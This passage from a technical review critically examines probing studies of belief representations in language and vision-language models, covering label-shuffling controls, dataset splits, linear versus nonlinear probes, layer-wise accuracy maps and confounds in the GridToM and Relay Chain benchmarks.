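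Majumdar and colleagues ran a version of this control on three of their four VLMs by randomly shuffling the labels and retraining the probes. Average accuracy was between 91.6 and 100% with the real labels and between 47.4 and 52.0% with the shuffled labels, and selectivity was at least 43 percentage points in every case. Bortoletto and colleagues got the same result in their text-only models, where probes trained on shuffled protagonist labels stayed at chance.

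Shuffling the labels of individual examples cannot show whether a probe trained on the real labels relies on spurious patterns, although both papers conclude from this control that their probes do not. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and any misleading cue in the scenes, such as a telltale phrase in the captions. It also leaves nothing in the training set that helps to predict the validation labels, so every probe should score about 50%, however flexible it is. In Hewitt and Liang's control, by contrast, a probe could memorise the labels because the same words recurred in the test sentences.

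A control with shuffled labels would expose an error in the code that let validation labels leak into training, and it directly measures how accurate a probe can be by luck. In Majumdar and colleagues' experiment, the highest accuracy of any single head with shuffled labels was 56.0%. The accuracies with the real labels are far above that, so the activations clearly contain information related to the labels.

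A control closer to the original would give each of GridToM's 27 maps a random label, shared by all scenes on that map. If probes could predict these labels for validation scenes, that would show they can recognise floor plans and memorise a label for each.

Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on only the first k principal components of the activations, the k directions along which the activations vary most, with k = 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. A probe on 100 components has 100 weights instead of several thousand, so it can memorise far less. In the Llama-2 models, these probes generally kept most of the original accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the shuffled labels that the probes do not depend on having thousands of weights. A collapse in accuracy would not have shown that the activations lacked belief information, which might still have been present along directions with little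 variation.

### Keeping related scenes together

Majumdar and colleagues kept half of their scenarios for the steering experiments, so they did not choose which heads to steer using the scenes on which they tested steering. Selection can still inflate the probe accuracies of the top-ranked heads, because the accuracies and the ranking both come from the same validation set within the other half.

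A thorough split of GridToM would hold out whole maps, for example by training on scenes from 20 of the 27 maps and validating on the other 7. Li and colleagues do not report such a split, so it is unclear whether their probes would work on new floor plans.

Matched pairs create another problem, which may explain why Bortoletto and colleagues' protagonist probes did worse than chance in the early layers in their text-only work. They attributed this to overfitting, and accuracy rose to chance when they cut training to fewer than ten iterations for Llama-2-7B-chat. But overfitting alone should reduce the probes to guessing, which would give 50% accuracy.

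One possible cause is that different versions of a story are split between the training and validation sets. Suppose the training set contains the version in which Noor sees the milk being swapped, and the statement that the pitcher contains almond milk is labelled "true" for her. In the validation set, she misses the swap, so the same statement is labelled "false". A probe that has memorised the statement's label and ignores what Noor saw will always get this wrong. Keeping all versions of a story in the same set would remove this effect.

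Bortoletto and colleagues chose to show accuracies below 50% unchanged. They report that Zhu and colleagues' code raises any such accuracy to 50%. This makes the results look tidier, but it also inflates any average over heads and hides a sign that the split may be at fault.

### Model size and prompt wording

Bortoletto and colleagues probed 12 text-only models on BigToM stories. The models came from two families, Llama-2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters and Pythia with 70 million to 12 billion. Probes predicted the omniscient label accurately in every model, reaching 95% even in the smallest Pythia. Accuracy on the protagonist label was much lower, at about 80% for Llama-2-13B and only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which is almost as large. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains the gap between these two models, since Llama-2 had nearly seven times as much.

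Accuracy rose with model size in both families. Fine-tuning for conversation also raised accuracy, most of all in small models. The best layer of the chat model was more accurate than the best layer of its base model by 20.0 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion. In curves fitted to these results, accuracy grows with the logarithm of model size in the Llama-2 base models and linearly with model size in the chat models. Each curve is based on only three models, so the close fit is weak evidence for either pattern.

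There is little evidence on how model size affects probe accuracy in VLMs. Majumdar and colleagues repeated their probing on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where the best belief probe reached 98.2% accuracy. The best head of the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B had already reached 100% on Relay Chain, so a larger model could not do better.

The prompt experiments tested whether accuracy survives changes that leave the belief the same. Bortoletto and colleagues compared the original format with four variations:

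| Variation | Change to the text | Effect on protagonist accuracy in Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ten random tokens before the statement | generally lower |
| Misleading | a second statement, taken from another story | lower in all models |
| Time specification | a note that the statement refers to the end of the story | generally lower |
| Initial belief | a sentence giving the character's first belief | higher |

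They had expected the note about time to help because some statements are true at the beginning of a story and false at the end. Accuracy on the omniscient label hardly changed, and even the misleading statement lowered it only to about 95%.

The drop with random tokens is the most informative, because adding ten meaningless tokens changes neither the story nor the statement. It suggests that what the probes detect about the protagonist depends partly on the format of the text. The VLM studies use fixed templates for their statements, which makes the labels reliable, but it is unclear whether the probes would be as accurate if a statement about the same scene were worded differently.

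### Linear and nonlinear probes

Zhu and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes on the heads of Mistral-7B. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. For a head that outputs 128 numbers, such a probe has 33,281 adjustable values, compared with 129 for logistic regression. Accuracy rose overall, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that some heads contain belief information in a more complex form than a linear probe can detect.

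That may be right, but a nonlinear probe can also compute something that the model has not computed. In the square example, the head's output contained only two separate facts, and logistic regression could not predict the protagonist label from them. A probe with a hidden layer of two units can. One unit outputs the sum of the two numbers when it is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for the negative of the sum. Adding the two outputs gives 2 whenever the protagonist believes the statement and 0 whenever she does not. The probe would score 100% on a head that had never combined the statement with what she saw.

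The main reason to prefer linear probes for beliefs is that they are too simple to succeed unless the model already represents the beliefs in a linearly separable form. But the models might choose actions using belief information that a linear probe does not find, which is why Majumdar and colleagues name nonlinear probes as an open extension of their study.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe that predicts both labels at once. It computes a linear score for each of the four combinations of omniscient and protagonist labels and chooses the combination with the highest score. The best head reached 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. This looks more impressive than the best protagonist probe's 78.3%, because a joint prediction is correct only if both labels are right.

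However, choosing the highest of four linear scores is not a linear operation. In the square example, each corner lies in a different direction from the centre, so four linear scores are enough to identify every corner. The corner determines the protagonist's belief, so the probe can predict that belief even though the head contains only the two separate facts. High accuracy on the joint label is therefore weaker evidence that the model has computed the belief than the same accuracy from a two-way probe on the protagonist label.

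## How accuracy varies across layers and heads

Researchers usually plot the accuracies of all their probes as a grid, with one row per layer and one column per head. The grid shows the layer at which heads begin to carry information about beliefs, and whether heads near the end of the model still carry it. In the published grids, the first layers carry little of this information, but results for the last layers differ, even for the same model. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, heads with accurate probes continue to the final layers on GridToM scenes, but on first-person video they gradually disappear after the middle layers.

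### Reading a map

A map of probe accuracy in LLaVA-NeXT-Video has 32 rows, one per layer, and 32 columns, one per head, and the shade of each cell gives the accuracy of one probe. The rows follow the order of computation, since each layer works on the results of the layers before it. The order of the columns is mostly arbitrary, so head 15 of layer 28 has no special connection to head 15 of layer 27. In some models, however, neighbouring heads in a layer share a value matrix, in groups of four in Mistral-7B and groups of seven in Qwen2-VL-7B. Heads in a group weight the same value vectors differently, so several accurate heads side by side may partly duplicate one another.

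Layers in models of different sizes should be compared by relative depth, because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model but only about a third of the way through an 80-layer one. Layer numbers can also differ by one, depending on whether counting starts at zero or one. Zhu and colleagues count heads from zero, since they list both a head 0 and a head 31 among the best heads of Mistral-7B, which has 32 heads per layer. Their "layer 10" is therefore probably the eleventh layer.

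### The text-only baseline

The maps of Mistral-7B, a text-only model, show a sharp contrast between the two labels. Many heads predict the omniscient label well in every part of the model except the first layers. For the protagonist label, most heads do no better than guessing, and the exceptions lie in the middle layers. Averaged over 100 splits of the data, the ten best heads for each label were as follows:

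| Label | Accuracy of the ten best heads | Their layers |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | 97.1–97.8% | 13 (three heads), 14 (six), 15 (one) |
| Protagonist | 76.5–78.3% | 10 (all ten) |
| Both at once (guessing gives 25%) | 77.9–79.0% | 12 (six), 14 (one), 15 (one), 16 (two) |

Accuracy on the protagonist label peaks three to five layers earlier than accuracy on the omniscient label. This is surprising because a head has to combine the statement with what the character noticed to predict the protagonist label, and we might expect that to happen deeper in the model.

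On head 27 of layer 12, the four-way probe, which predicts both labels at once, gets both right 79.0% of the time, so it gets the protagonist label right at least that often. A two-way probe for the protagonist label scores at most 76.5% on the same head, because this head is not among the ten best. Unlike a two-way linear probe, a four-way probe can recover the protagonist's belief from two separate facts. The heads in layer 12 may therefore carry the two facts without fully combining them, although a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

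Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-7B, another text-only model. On stories from ToMi, linear probes could accurately predict the omniscient label from most of its heads, but could also predict the protagonist label from only a few of those heads, in the middle layers.

### Maps of vision-language models

In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Li and colleagues could accurately predict the protagonist's belief on GridToM from many heads between the middle and last layers, but not from the initial layers. They also mapped Qwen2-VL's heads, and report that accuracies vary across models and tasks. They published heat maps without a table of accuracies, so we cannot compare their best heads with the 78.3% in Mistral-7B. The heads clearly differ in depth, though. Mistral-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The best heads for the protagonist's belief are about a third of the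 way through Mistral-7B, while the example that Li and colleagues single out in LLaVA-NeXT-Video, head 15 of layer 28, is about nine-tenths of the way through.

The researchers also plotted this head's outputs in two dimensions, where true and false examples partly overlapped. The two groups may still be separable in the head's full 128 dimensions, so the plot is consistent with high probe accuracy, but it does not support a clean separation.

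Li and colleagues made two more maps of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, one for each label, using their hand-picked examples from MMToM-QA. Again, only some heads separated true from false statements. The researchers take this as a sign that the method also works on more realistic video. The true and false examples differed only in their text. The protagonist map is hard to interpret because an accurate head may only be detecting the words "there is". The omniscient map is more informative because its label does not have this shortcut.

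VisionToM maps probe accuracy across the attention heads of LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for two tasks. Heads with accurate probes were spread widely over the layers when the task was to distinguish intact frames from slightly altered ones. When the video stayed the same and the probes had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, the accurate heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and accuracy declined in later layers. The same pattern appeared in separate maps for questions about the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions.

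Probe accuracy in the middle layers was highest for goals. LLaVA-NeXT-Video also does best on questions about goals, answering 61.5% correctly, compared with 38.9% for beliefs and 24.0% for actions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model answers goal questions better because its heads are more sensitive to goals. That is possible, but three tasks are too few to establish a link, and a person's goal may just be easier to see from what they are doing.

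A head that distinguishes right from wrong answers can still appear as a pale cell in these maps. When Liu and colleagues plotted the activations for the goal questions, some incorrect answers lay close to the correct answers to other questions. Suppose a head's output is 1 for the wrong answer to one question and 2 for the right one, and 3 for the wrong answer to another question and 4 for the right one. The right answer to each question has the higher value, but any single threshold classifies at most three of the four answers correctly. A probe must use one threshold for all questions, so its accuracy can understate how well such a head separates right from wrong answers. The risk is greater for EgoToM, where every question has its own answers, than for GridToM, where the statements differ only in a few colours.

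### Averages without a map

Majumdar and colleagues give no layer-by-layer results for Relay Chain. Their headline accuracies for belief probes are 78.1% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 81.5% for Qwen2-VL, 93.3% for InternVL2.5-8B and 94.5% for Gemma-4-E4B. Gemma's heads output 320 numbers each instead of 128, so its probes have more input features. But InternVL2.5's probes are almost as accurate with 128, so head width cannot be the main reason for the differences.

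For Qwen2-VL, they also report the average over all 784 heads and the accuracy of the best head, at four points in the traveller's journey:

| What the probe predicts | Average, first quarter of the journey | Average, whole journey | Best head, at every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (did the protagonist see the event?) | 69.9% | 69.3% | 100% |
| Knowledge (can it tell whether the event happened?) | 91.9% | 90.4% | 100% |
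| Intent (should it act?) | 95.6% | 94.3% | 100% |

The average accuracy of 69% is barely better than the 66% that a probe would reach by detecting only whether a statement contains the word "not". The event happens in 300 of the 444 scenarios, and the protagonist sees it only in the TB layouts of those 300. "The protagonist did not see it" is therefore the correct statement in 588 of the 888 cases, which makes 50% the wrong baseline. The control with shuffled labels cannot reveal a cue of this kind.

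The intent row is even harder to explain by beliefs. For lever-holders, the protagonists in 294 of the 444 scenarios, the belief and intent labels are identical, and the scenes are the same. Yet the averages differ by 25 percentage points. The main remaining difference is the text, so the wording must have a large effect on how many heads look informative.

The average accuracy for intent is 94.3%, so if uninformative heads score 50%, there can be at most about 90 of them, or just over three layers' worth, even if all the other heads score 100%. Most of the early layers must therefore predict the intent label quite well. This would be surprising if the label required several steps of reasoning, but not if it is easy to guess from the words.

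Accuracy is already perfect after a quarter of the journey, which Majumdar and colleagues interpret as a sign that the representation forms early. At this stage, the probe probably relies on something other than the frames, most likely the text, because a counter scenario differs from its counterpart only in that the event never takes place, and early frames are unlikely to show whether the traveller will cross the gate.

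### Early layers

Probe accuracy is at chance in the first layers, but the probes read only the last token, so the relevant facts may already be present at other tokens.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found an example of this in the text-only Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and another sentence says whether one can observe the other. If Bob cannot observe Carla, the right answer when asked what he believes her container holds is "unknown". To find where the model keeps the information about who can see whom, they ran it on a story with the opposite visibility sentence, copied some of the resulting residual-stream vectors into the run on the original story, and checked whether the answer changed.

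Copying the vectors at the visibility sentence changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, while copying those at the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the researchers had to copy both sets to change the answer. The information was therefore available at the visibility sentence from layer 10, but did not reach the question and answer tokens in usable form until about 20 layers later. A probe on the last token could easily have missed it in those 20 layers.

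GridToM captions contain a very similar sentence, about whether the yellow agent can see what happens outside its room. A VLM may likewise process this sentence in its early layers and move the result to the last token only in later layers.

Chance accuracy on the protagonist label may also mean that the last token has both necessary facts but the model has not yet combined them. If probes at a layer are accurate for the omniscient label but not for the protagonist label, information about the statement's truth has reached the last token, but either the character's perspective is missing or the model has not combined the two. In the first layers of Mistral-7B, the probes fail on both labels.

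### Middle layers

To carry information about a belief, an attention head at the last token has to attend to the right earlier tokens and copy information from them. Prakash and colleagues describe how Llama-3-70B does this through a process they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is the content the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head puts a high weight on the earlier token and brings the payload forward.

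Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. This "ordering ID" is present at the words for the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup as an address, together with the drink's own ID, "second". This takes place around layers 33 to 38.
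3. At the final token, it uses the IDs of the character and container in the question as a pointer. The match brings back the ID "second", which the final token holds from layer 34 to layer 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses this ID as a new pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test the last two steps, the researchers took the final token's vector from another story, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink. They copied it into the run of the original story, where the answer was "coffee". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The vector evidently contained the ID "first" at those layers, and the model used it to look up the drink. They repeated this on 80 pairs of stories, and found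 the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

If VLMs work in a similar way, an accurate head in the middle layers may carry a reference to a belief's content instead of the content itself. In a GridToM scene, a head could carry only "first" or "second", meaning the first or second room that the white agent enters, and a later component could compare that room with the one in the statement. This account is plausible, but the experiments used text-only models that had to answer a question, while the probes were applied at the end of a bare statement.

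A VLM also has to move information from the frames to the last token. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) identified two routes. On the direct route, the last token gets the information by attending to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the words of the question first collect the information, and the last token then reads it from those words.

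To tell which route a model uses, they ran it on two images that call for different answers to the same question. They then copied the residual-stream vectors of either the image tokens or the text tokens from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Let x be the original input, x̃ the input with the other image, and ỹ the correct answer for x̃. The effect of copying is the restoration score:

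$$R = \frac{p_{\text{copied}} - p_x}{p_{\tilde{x}} - p_x}$$

Each p is the probability the model assigns to $\tilde{y}$: $p_x$ for the original input, $p_{\tilde{x}}$ for the input with the other image, and $p_{\text{copied}}$ for the original input with the copied vectors.

If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.02 for the first image and 0.92 for the second, and copying raises the first probability to 0.65, the score is (0.65 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.7. A high score for the text tokens means they already contain the visual information the answer depends on.

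In a coarser test, Salazar and colleagues copied the text tokens' vectors in all layers at once, so that the text tokens carried information from one image and the image tokens from the other. They then counted how often the answer of Qwen3-VL-4B followed the text tokens:

| Task | Coloured shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
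| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

Information about relations between objects moved from the image tokens to the text tokens in the intermediate layers. After that, changing the image tokens no longer affected the answer. The key results also held in other models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the route through the text tokens to recognise objects.

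The text-mediated route seems more likely for GridToM, because whether an agent is inside a room is a relation between two things in the image. The information would then reach the last token only after passing through the text tokens, which would be another reason for low accuracy in the early layers. But GridToM scenes are also simple drawings, and the model used the direct route to locate a single object in simple drawings. Which route applies to GridToM remains a guess, because none of the three tasks involved beliefs.

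*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a different route. The researchers blocked attention heads from passing image information to particular text tokens and found that it goes directly only to the final token and to the words that introduce the assistant's turn. They suggest that the meaning of the question reaches these tokens first, and that certain heads then retrieve the image information needed to answer it. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. The methods may also matter, since Salazar and colleagues showed that a model can switch to the text-mediated route when researchers block the direct one, so blocking can reveal a backup route that the model does not normally use.

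If heads do fetch visual information in response to a question, probing with bare statements may miss some of this activity. When the model reads "The white agent is now in the purple room", some of the heads that would help answer a question about the agent's belief may fetch nothing relevant. Maps made by probing with such statements would then underestimate what these heads do when the model answers a question.

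### Late layers

Accuracy in VisionToM's maps declines after the middle layers, but the model may still hold the information. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) explains that each layer of a VLM updates the existing vectors instead of replacing them. A probe on a head reads only one part of one layer's update. Suppose a head in layer 15 adds a vector u to the last token's residual stream when an answer is correct and −u when it is incorrect. Unless a later layer cancels this vector, it will still be in the residual stream at layer 30. A probe on a layer 30 head that collects something unrelated, such as the colour of a shirt, will still score at chance.

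Later layers can cancel what earlier layers compute, so the information may not survive to the end of the model. Probes on the residual stream in the last layers of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, with the same EgoToM answers, would show whether it does.

High accuracy in late heads is also easy to misread. If a head at the last token attends only to that token, its output is $W_V x_i$, a linear function of the token's residual stream. Such a head can simply pass on information that an earlier layer computed. Many accurate heads in the late layers may therefore mostly be copying a single result.

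This fits the explanation that Li and colleagues give for the accurate late heads in GridToM. They argue that a two-dimensional grid contains so little information that implicit beliefs easily propagate to the final layers. In a kitchen or a workshop, other details might compete with the belief. But the GridToM and VisionToM experiments differ in much more than the complexity of the scenes:

| | GridToM | VisionToM, answer probes |
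|---|---|---|
| Input besides the statement or answer | seven frames and a caption | 24 frames and a question |
| Statements | a few fixed sentences with different colours | different answers for every question |
| "True" means | matches the protagonist's belief | is the designated correct answer |
| Frames in true and false examples | the same in TB scenes, different in FB scenes | always the same |

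The last row of the table may matter most. In GridToM's false-belief (FB) scenes, Li and colleagues used the video from the protagonist's viewpoint for the true examples and the omniscient video for the false ones, so a probe can partly succeed by detecting which video the model received. VisionToM's map for altered frames also compares examples with different frames, and its accurate heads are spread widely over the layers. When the frames stayed the same, accuracy declined after the middle layers. The accuracy of GridToM's late heads may therefore come from the difference between the videos and have little to do with the simplicity of the scenes.

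Majumdar and colleagues ran a suitable control on Relay Chain, whose examples originally had a similar difference in viewpoint. When they retrained the probes with the omniscient view and the same caption for both statements, the accuracy of the best head changed by no more than two percentage points. The best head therefore does not need the difference in viewpoint to reach high accuracy. This result covers only one head per model, so it does not show whether the late layers as a whole would remain accurate. Repeating the GridToM maps with the omniscient video throughout would test this directly.

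Late heads might also reflect the answer the model is about to give. In Llama-3-70B, the final token contains the answer itself after layer 56, about 70% of the way through the model. Prakash and colleagues analysed only cases the model answered correctly, so the answer and the character's belief always agreed.

In GridToM, the model's answers often differ from the correct labels. Given video and captions, LLaVA-NeXT-Video correctly answers 53.2% of first-order true-belief questions and 42.8% of false-belief questions, which is close to chance. If its late heads encoded only the forthcoming answer, probes trained on the correct labels would also be close to chance, but Li and colleagues found many that were more accurate than that. The comparison is imperfect because the model answered questions in one experiment and read statements in the other. Even so, the difference between the videos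 is a more convincing explanation for the late heads' probe accuracy in GridToM than an emerging answer.

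## Separating true-belief from false-belief conditions

A probe that detects only the real state of the world gives the same output whether or not the protagonist saw the change. That output matches the protagonist's belief in every true-belief scene and contradicts it in every false-belief scene, so an average over both conditions hides the difference. Scoring the conditions separately reveals such a probe, but not one that recognises the condition from a cue other than belief, and the video datasets contain several such cues.

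### The condition as an exclusive-or

In the earlier formula $y_p = s \cdot y_o$, s is +1 in TB scenes and −1 in FB scenes. Multiplying both sides by $y_o$ gives

$$s = y_p \cdot y_o$$

If the two labels are coded as 0 and 1, the false-belief indicator (FB) is their exclusive-or, which equals 1 only when they differ. Any two of these three values determine the third, but in a balanced dataset, knowing just one gives no information about either of the others.

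Suppose a probe detects reality with accuracy q. On protagonist labels it scores q in TB scenes and 1 − q in FB scenes. If a share t of the scenes are TB, its pooled accuracy is

$$t\,q + (1-t)(1-q)$$

In the text-only Mistral-7B, a probe on the best head predicts the omniscient label with 97.8% accuracy. If the same probe were scored on protagonist labels, it would get 97.8% in true-belief scenes, 2.2% in false-belief scenes and exactly 50% overall when the two are equally common. With three true-belief scenes for every false-belief scene, it would score 73.9% and could be mistaken for a fairly good belief probe.

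### Accuracy in each condition

Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on both conditions together but scored each condition separately. A protagonist probe's output agrees with reality at a rate of $(a_{TB} + 1 - a_{FB})/2$, where $a_{TB}$ and $a_{FB}$ are its accuracies in the true-belief and false-belief conditions. A probe with no bias towards or away from reality has a rate of 50%.

| Head in layer 10 of Mistral-7B | TB accuracy | FB accuracy | Agreement with reality |
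|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (the best overall) | 80.7% | 76.2% | 52% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 79.5% | 48% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 70.5% | 56% |

Five of the ten best heads do better on true-belief scenes and five on false-belief scenes, so these probes are not just detecting the real state of affairs. In contrast, when Mistral-7B itself is asked what the character believes, it is right in 95% of true-belief stories but 33% of false-belief stories. If all its answers were valid, it named the real state of affairs 81% of the time across both conditions.

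Matched scenes allow a stricter score, the share of pairs with both versions answered correctly. In GridToM, the two versions have opposite correct answers, so a model that names the same room both times gets exactly one right. Li and colleagues report that LLaVA-NeXT-Video, given video and captions, answered 53.2% of TB questions and 42.8% of FB questions correctly, but got both right in only 0.8% of pairs. It therefore got exactly one right in 53.2 + 42.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 94.4% of pairs. Unless many answers were invalid, the model almost always named the same room whether the door was open or closed. Probes could be scored the same way, but neither Li and colleagues nor Majumdar and colleagues report such a score.

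### Training on one condition and testing on the other

A probe trained only on TB scenes has no reason to prefer the protagonist's belief to reality, since the labels are identical. Testing it on FB scenes shows which of the two it learned:

| What the probe learned from TB scenes | Accuracy on protagonist labels in FB scenes |
|---|---|
| The real state of the world | near 0% |
| The protagonist's belief | about as high as in TB scenes |
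| A cue unrelated to either label in FB scenes | about 50% |

A head can encode belief even when the probe scores near zero. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, $3y_o$ and $y_p$, so that it encodes reality three times as strongly as belief. In TB scenes the outputs are (3, 1) for true statements and (−3, −1) for false ones, and the best-separating direction is (3, 1). In an FB scene where the protagonist believes the statement, the output is (−3, 1) and its dot product with that direction is −9 + 1 = −8, so the probe is wrong. The probe is also wrong in every other FB scene, although the second number alone gives the protagonist's belief perfectly. A probe trained on both conditions would learn to use that number.

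The full check also includes training on FB scenes and testing on TB scenes. A probe trained on FB scenes can succeed by detecting whether the statement is true and giving the opposite label, but it would then fail on TB scenes. High accuracy in both directions would be good evidence that the probe uses the same belief signal in each condition. The two VLM studies with TB and FB scenes do not report this test.

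### Four clusters and a four-way probe

With the omniscient label on the horizontal axis and the protagonist label on the vertical axis, the four kinds of example form the corners of a square. The TB corners are at the ends of one diagonal and the FB corners are at the ends of the other. A vertical line separates true statements from false ones, and a horizontal line separates statements the protagonist believes from those she does not. No straight line separates TB from FB, because the diagonals cross at the centre. A linear score that is positive at both TB corners is also positive at the centre, so it cannot be negative at both FB corners.

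A four-way probe gets round this by computing one score per corner and choosing the highest. Let the four weight vectors point at the corners, and take a head output of (0.8, −0.6):

| Corner (omniscient, protagonist) | Condition | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | TB | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| (−1, −1) | TB | −0.2 | 0.13 |
| (+1, −1) | FB | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| (−1, +1) | FB | −1.4 | 0.04 |

The softmax function computes the probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials. The probe predicts the corner where the statement is correct and the protagonist does not believe it, so the scene is false-belief (FB).

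In Mistral-7B, four-way probes do better on TB stories than on FB stories in all ten of the best heads:

| Head (layer, head) | Overall | TB | FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 27 (the best overall) | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |
| 15, 8 (the largest gap) | 78.4% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| 14, 1 (the smallest gap) | 77.9% | 79.2% | 78.5% |

Zhu and colleagues compare these figures with 25% for guessing, but that baseline is too low. Many heads predict the omniscient label (whether the statement is correct) almost perfectly, and a probe that always got this label right but guessed the condition at random would already score 50%. If head 27 of layer 12 predicts the omniscient label with 97% accuracy, its overall accuracy of 79.0% means it also gets the condition right in about 81% of those cases. That is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, but much less impressive than 79% against 25%.

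A linear probe can also separate TB from FB scenes if the four clusters do not lie in one plane. If a head's output includes a third number for the condition itself, copied from a sentence about who can see what, the clusters form a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. A linear probe that distinguishes TB from FB scenes is therefore using a direct signal of the condition, which may come from a closed door or a phrase in the caption.

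Li and colleagues describe four non-overlapping clusters for head 15 of layer 28 in LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Their labels do not quite follow the algebra above, because a "true" omniscient label requires the omniscient video as well as a correct inference. Two clusters may therefore be far apart only because the model received different videos.

### Which video the model received

Li and colleagues deliberately used different videos for GridToM's true and false examples in first-order false-belief scenes, because they wanted to find attention heads that are sensitive to differences in perspective as well as to correct inferences about belief.

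The pairing gives a probe an easy cue, because only the true examples in FB scenes use the protagonist's view, which hides everything beyond the closed door. A probe that predicted "true" whenever part of the picture was hidden would score 100% on FB scenes and 50% on TB scenes, or 75% overall. With two more facts it could do even better. Let v be 1 if the model received the protagonist's view and 0 otherwise, and suppose each false example uses the statement that the protagonist does not believe. The linear score $y_o + s + 4v - 1$ then gives the right sign in every case:

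| Example | $y_o$ | s | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB, true | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| TB, false | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| FB, true | −1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| FB, false | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A protagonist probe could thus be perfectly accurate on a head that encodes three separate facts: whether the statement is correct, whether the door is open and which video was shown. The head would not have to compute what the yellow agent believes. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has shown that GridToM's probes work this way.

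Using the same video for true and false examples would settle the question. With v constant, the four examples again form the corners of a square, and a linear probe on a head that encodes the remaining two facts separately can reach at most 75% accuracy. The best heads on Relay Chain passed this control, but Li and colleagues do not report it for GridToM.

### Captions that state the condition

The sentence in GridToM's captions about what the yellow agent can see reveals whether the condition is true-belief or false-belief, and the models' answers suggest that it affects accuracy. Qwen2-VL got both versions right in 23.6% of pairs with captions, but in only 5.2% without them. LLaVA-NeXT-Video was close to zero with or without captions.

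The obvious control is to remove the captions and retrain the probes. If they can no longer predict the protagonist label in both conditions, the earlier accuracy depended on the text. Swapping the captions would be more informative. If the model received the open-door video with the closed-door caption, a probe that relied on the caption would treat the scene as FB, and one that relied on the frames would treat it as TB.

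Relay Chain has a similar cue, because the captions of true examples in FB scenes include a clause about what the protagonist cannot see. Majumdar and colleagues tested the clause by inserting it into TB captions without changing what the protagonist could see. Probes trained on this difference stayed near chance. The clause is therefore not enough by itself, but a probe could still combine it with other information, as in the three-fact example above.

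### What the layout gives away

In Relay Chain, the lever and the gate are visible from the first frame, so the condition can be identified before anything happens. This may help explain why the probe on the best Qwen2-VL head already reaches 100% accuracy after a quarter of the journey.

A probe that used only the layout, predicting that the protagonist sees the event in every TB layout and in no FB layout, would be right in 744 of 888 cases (83.8%). It would be right in all 444 FB cases and in the 300 TB cases where the event takes place, but wrong in the 144 TB cases where the event never happens.

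The belief probes for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL have headline accuracies below this figure, so knowledge of the layout could explain them. The accuracies for InternVL2.5 and Gemma-4 are about ten percentage points above it.

The layout alone cannot explain an accuracy of 100%, because a perfect probe also needs information about whether the event happens. Repeating the early measurement without captions would show whether that information comes from the text. If accuracy fell to about 84%, with the errors concentrated in true-belief scenes without an event, the probe would have been combining the layout with the caption.

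The knowledge label is different because the layout fully determines it, so perfect probe accuracy early on is unsurprising. It shows at most that the model encodes who is near what.

Placing the protagonist in the same spot in both conditions, with a wall blocking its view in one of them, would remove the cue, but the probe might then learn to detect the wall. Changing the order of events is a better solution. In GridToM, the yellow agent could close its door only after the white agent had reached the purple room. The last frame would show a closed door, as in an FB scene, but the yellow agent's belief would be true. A probe that had learned "closed door means FB" would misclassify these scenes.

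### Why scenes without the event are useful

Relay Chain's counter scenarios distinguish strategies that look the same when the event always happens. For example, the correct answer to whether the protagonist saw the event is "yes" only in a true-belief (TB) layout where the event happens.

| Strategy | Event, TB | Event, FB | No event, TB | No event, FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
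| Report whether the event happened | right | wrong | right | right |
| Report whether the layout allows a view | right | right | wrong | right |
| Combine the view with the event | right | right | right | right |

The last two columns are needed to distinguish always saying "yes" from reporting the event, and reading the layout from tracking what the protagonist saw. The second confusion is more serious for probing, because without those columns a probe that detected only the layout would look like a perfect belief probe.

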